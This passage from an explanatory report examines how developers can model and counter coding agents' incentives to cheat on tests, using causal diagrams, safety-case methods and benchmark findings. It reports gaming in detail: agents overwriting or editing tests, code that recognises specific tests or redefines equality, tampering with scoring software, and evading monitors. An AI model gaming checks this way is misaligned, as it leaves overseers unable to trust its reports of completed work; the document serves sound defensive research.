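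An average d can mislead in the same way. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of direct edits to the tests but only 10% of subtler changes. A red team that tries both equally often will measure d as 0.5, but an agent that makes only subtle changes faces a d of 0.1 and earns 0.8. The model should use the detection rate for the method the agent would choose, just as the bioterrorism assessment should have modeled the attack a terrorist would choose after seeing the defences.

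### Removing the arrow

The developer could instead prevent the agent from affecting the tests. This would remove the agent's instrumental control incentive on the test files for any value of d, but the safety case would have to show that the model is right to omit the arrow from the agent's choice to those files.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. It also told the agents not to modify the tests. In one set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time.

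Making the test files read-only worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mostly cheated by altering them. Agents could still cheat by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or by redefining "equals" so that any answer counted as correct.

Suppose the developer's diagram has five nodes: the agent's choice, the code it submits, the test files used for scoring, the test result and the reward. Arrows run from the choice to the code, from the code and the test files to the result, and from the result to the reward. An arrow from the choice to the test files would restore the incentive, but file permissions can rule it out. An arrow from the code to the test files would also restore the incentive and is easier to overlook. Even if the agent can't edit the test files directly, its code runs alongside the tests and might overwrite those files.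 Zhong and colleagues cite a METR report of models replacing a program's clock function to trick the scoring system.

The agent could also tamper with the software that runs the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, reviewed a model's behaviour in training tasks that the team had already made harder to exploit. The model tampered with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the software that ran them in 8.3%. A diagram that included only the test files would have left out the more common form of tampering.

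Hiding the tests removes a different arrow, the information arrow from the test files to the agent's choice. An agent can't easily write code to recognise a test it has never seen. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only instead avoided most of that loss. The developer may have to choose between a stronger safety argument and a more useful agent.

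### Seven steps

Other people have already run into most of the ways this model could fail. The table lists the steps of a procedure and the failure each one is meant to prevent.

| Step | Failure it answers |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Define nodes that pass the clarity test | DeepMind's top claim named neither the model nor the deployment |
| 2. Have separate teams draw rival diagrams | Redrawing the agent's boundary can make an incentive disappear |
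| 3. Search for missing arrows | Oil companies used a false bidding model for fifteen years |
| 4. Start from base rates | Nineteen old oil fields gave better forecasts than the operators' models |
| 5. Record predictions before testing | A developer can add an arrow afterwards and say it was always implied |
| 6. Score the predictions | Oil forecasting methods grew more elaborate without becoming more accurate |
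| 7. Keep the modellers independent of the release decision | A drug project's manager may earn a bonus if the next trial starts |

"The agent alters the tests" fails the clarity test because it is unclear whether code that recognises a test counts as altering it. The developer could use two nodes instead. One records whether any test file differs, at the time of scoring, from a stored copy. The other records whether the code passes the visible tests but fails equivalent ones that the agent hasn't seen.

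The two teams should work from the same task description and source code without seeing each other's diagrams. The developer should investigate any arrow that only one team drew. Someone should then add each arrow that both teams left out, one at a time, and check whether it creates a path to the reward. In the five-node diagram, this would reveal the arrow from the code to the test files even if both teams had overlooked it.

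#### Choosing a base rate

Base rates can help a lot when comparable cases exist. *Debiasing Production Forecasts Through Reference Class Forecasting* (2020), a master's thesis at the University of Stavanger, adjusted Norwegian production forecasts using the record of other fields. It reports that the share of outcomes inside the forecasts' 80% ranges rose from 33% to 77%.

For the detection rate, the developer could start with the language-model monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested. They caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the tasks based on real projects. Even 42% is well above the 20% threshold, which supports the experts' estimate. But on an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing, cheating has a higher expected reward whenever d is below 50%, so the weaker monitors wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat. The agents also hadn't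 been trained against these monitors, and such training could teach them which methods go unnoticed.

A base rate for how often agents cheat is harder to find. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one set of tasks and 2.9% of another, although Zhong and colleagues had altered the tests in both sets in the same way. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones in every commercial coding agent it compared. The effect of ability is also unclear. More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, but *SpecBench* (2026) found more reward hacking among weaker models on long programming tasks. A developer should therefore choose cases where the tasks and training resemble those of the agent being modeled, and report the range instead of one average.

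A record of past tampering can also be misleading about whether tampering helps. In the Qwen team's data, attempts that involved tampering with the tests succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The lower rate could mean that tampering doesn't help, or that agents tamper mostly when they are stuck and might have done even worse without it. To find out, the developer would have to compare attempts at the same tasks with tampering possible and with it blocked.

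#### Predictions, scores and who makes them

Rival diagrams are most useful when they predict different things. Suppose one team expects read-only tests to end the cheating, while the other expects the agent to switch to writing code that recognises the tests. Before training starts, both teams should record how often each kind of cheating already happens and give P10 and P90 estimates of how often it will happen afterwards.

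Twenty such forecasts would be enough to reveal errors as large as Norway's. If a team is well calibrated, there is only about a 4% chance that five or more of the twenty outcomes will fall below its P10. If 40% of outcomes fall below the P10 in the long run, the chance is about 95%. (This assumes independent forecasts, so they should come from different training environments and, if possible, different models.)

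A developer shouldn't rely on the monitor used in training to measure outcomes. The Qwen team penalised its model whenever a monitor saw it taking a known shortcut. Across three benchmarks, successes that used a shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and clean successes rose from 40% to 61%. But the monitor also decided which successes were clean, so a success that used a shortcut it missed would have counted as clean. The team reduced this risk during training by having an AI reviewer check samples of the model's work for new shortcuts, which it then added to the monitor's list. A separate detector or a sample read by people would be a better final test.

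The modellers also need some protection against favouring the conclusion their employer hopes for. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who build a safety case for their own system tend to reason towards the conclusion that it is safe. It recommends appointing critics to look for flaws, first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company and finally from outside it. It cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

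They expect the two sides' biases to mostly cancel out, as in a courtroom. The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment makes this look optimistic, since both sides had something to defend and outside reviewers couldn't read the assessment. The opponents need the same access to the training environment as the people who built it, and neither group's pay should depend on the release.

### Software and language models

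A developer can do the graphical analysis with PyCID, a free Python library. The developer lists the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and which are values, and the library returns the nodes that pass each test for incentives. If the developer adds probabilities, the library can also calculate the best policy, which for the invented agent would mean comparing 1 − 2d with 0.6. With a short script, the developer could add each missing arrow in turn and repeat the analysis.

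*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes tests for incentives that work only on diagrams with one decision. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page still lists that limit for version 0.8.2, although the library can also find equilibria among several agents. A real coding agent makes hundreds of decisions, so the developer would have to analyse them one at a time. The software may also need maintenance, since a 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, dates the last code change to September 2023.

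Deciding what to draw is the slow part, and language models can help with it. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to build diagrams with PyCID. A model reads a task and the list of available actions, then adds nodes and arrows one by one. A checker looks for loops and disconnected parts. The agent keeps the finished diagram in its prompt and can revise it after each action.

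In tests on a simulated phone, GPT-4o agents that could revise their diagrams during a task refused 80% of risky tasks, about three times as many as with an existing safety prompt. Without revision, they refused only 37%. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and only the text messages revealed that the friend was planning a theft, a risk that the first draft of a diagram can easily miss. Each action cost about three times as much with the method, though on one benchmark a smaller model could draw the diagrams at half the cost with similar results.

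These results show that drawing a diagram can make an agent more careful, but Hahm and colleagues didn't measure whether the diagrams were complete, and the checker can detect a loop but not a missing arrow. The diagrams' value nodes also represent what the agent ought to achieve, such as finishing the task or protecting privacy, while an incentive model needs to represent the reward that training actually gives.

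Two of the weaker models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions planted in the task. Current models are much more capable, but a developer still shouldn't let the agent being examined write the files that another model uses to draw the diagram. Drafts from several models would make good rival diagrams for people to check.

### Keeping a record of doubts

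The search for missing arrows will produce a list of doubts, or defeaters, and the safety case should preserve them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively looking for defeaters and recording them to counter confirmation bias. But engineers record them inconsistently, according to Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for a good record and designed a standard card to meet them. A simplified card for the invented agent might look like this:

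| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What | Submitted code can overwrite the test files while the tests run |
| Who | The second diagram team |
| When | Before training, in version 3 of the environment |
| Where | Every task that runs the code and the tests together |
| Why | It restores the path from the agent's choice through the test files to the reward |
| How to deal with it | Run the code in one environment and check its answers in another |
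| Remaining risk | The code may still recognise the tests |
| Review again | Whenever the scoring software changes |

The last row may be the most useful, because an engineer who speeds up scoring a year later may not know that the safety case depended on the separation. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet studied whether engineers find them useful.

Counting how many doubts on such a list have been resolved can mislead, because some doubts matter more than others. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method that reports the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. An argument with nine of its ten defeaters resolved may still fail if the tenth is that the agent can rewrite its tests. A defeater's importance also depends on the rest of the argument. Barrett and colleagues left some defeaters open in their case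 for the hypothetical robotics company. Many of them would have been fatal to an argument that the system was incapable of harm, but they mattered less because the case relied mainly on safeguards.

Language models can help find defeaters as well as draft diagrams. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes earlier work that used such models to write safety cases and look for flaws, but found no work that had automated the review itself.

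### Time, precision and a cheaper alternative

Following every step may take too long, and a company might finish analyzing a model after it has stopped selling it. A careful elicitation can last several months, and DeepMind expected its safety case to cover any successor to Gemini released within four months. The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so even a good diagram will eventually go out of date.

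But much of the work concerns the training environment, which a developer can analyse before training and may reuse for several models. Removing an arrow requires no elicitation. Bayer's consultant finished a much larger analysis in three weeks, though with unlimited access to the experts. The developer would still have to check what each new model pursues, and it couldn't analyse thousands of environments this thoroughly. It should use the full procedure only for incentives that the safety case depends on, and quicker checks for the rest.

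A more serious worry is that the numbers will look more reliable than they are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. At 97% each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 81% if the parts are independent, and nobody can reliably tell 97% from 99.3% by judgment. They also had simulated experts estimate the probability of various doubts, with answers such as "71% ± 6%". The 6% measures how much the answers varied across repeated runs, not whether 71% was right.

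The developer can avoid much of this by reporting the threshold instead of a probability. "Altering the tests raises the expected reward if the monitor catches less than 20% of attempts, or less than 50% on impossible tasks" follows directly from the rewards. Engineers can see from it what to measure, and a reviewer who distrusts the experts can still use it. If the company does report a probability, it should show how the figure would change if its experts were as badly calibrated as the oil forecasters. Even with these steps, an incentive model can't provide a credible one-in-a-million estimate for a safety case that needs one.

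Perhaps the developer should skip the incentive model and watch what the agent does. Zhong and colleagues caught agents cheating without a theory of incentives, by giving them impossible tasks and counting the passes. The agents also revealed tricks that a team might never have thought to include in an incentive model, such as code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Such tests are quick to repeat on every new AI model, and they don't require anyone to guess what it is pursuing.

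Test results can vary widely with the test conditions. On one set of impossible tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On another, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. A developer that tested only with strict instructions could conclude that its agent doesn't cheat, then sell it to customers who write looser instructions. An incentive model can help the developer choose which conditions to vary, such as the difficulty of the task or the agent's access to the tests.

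For a coding agent, direct testing should still come first and take most of the budget. An incentive model is worth building before training, when there is no trained agent to test and the reward is still easy to change. It is also useful where a realistic test would be dangerous, for example if the agent could disable the monitoring on a company's live servers.
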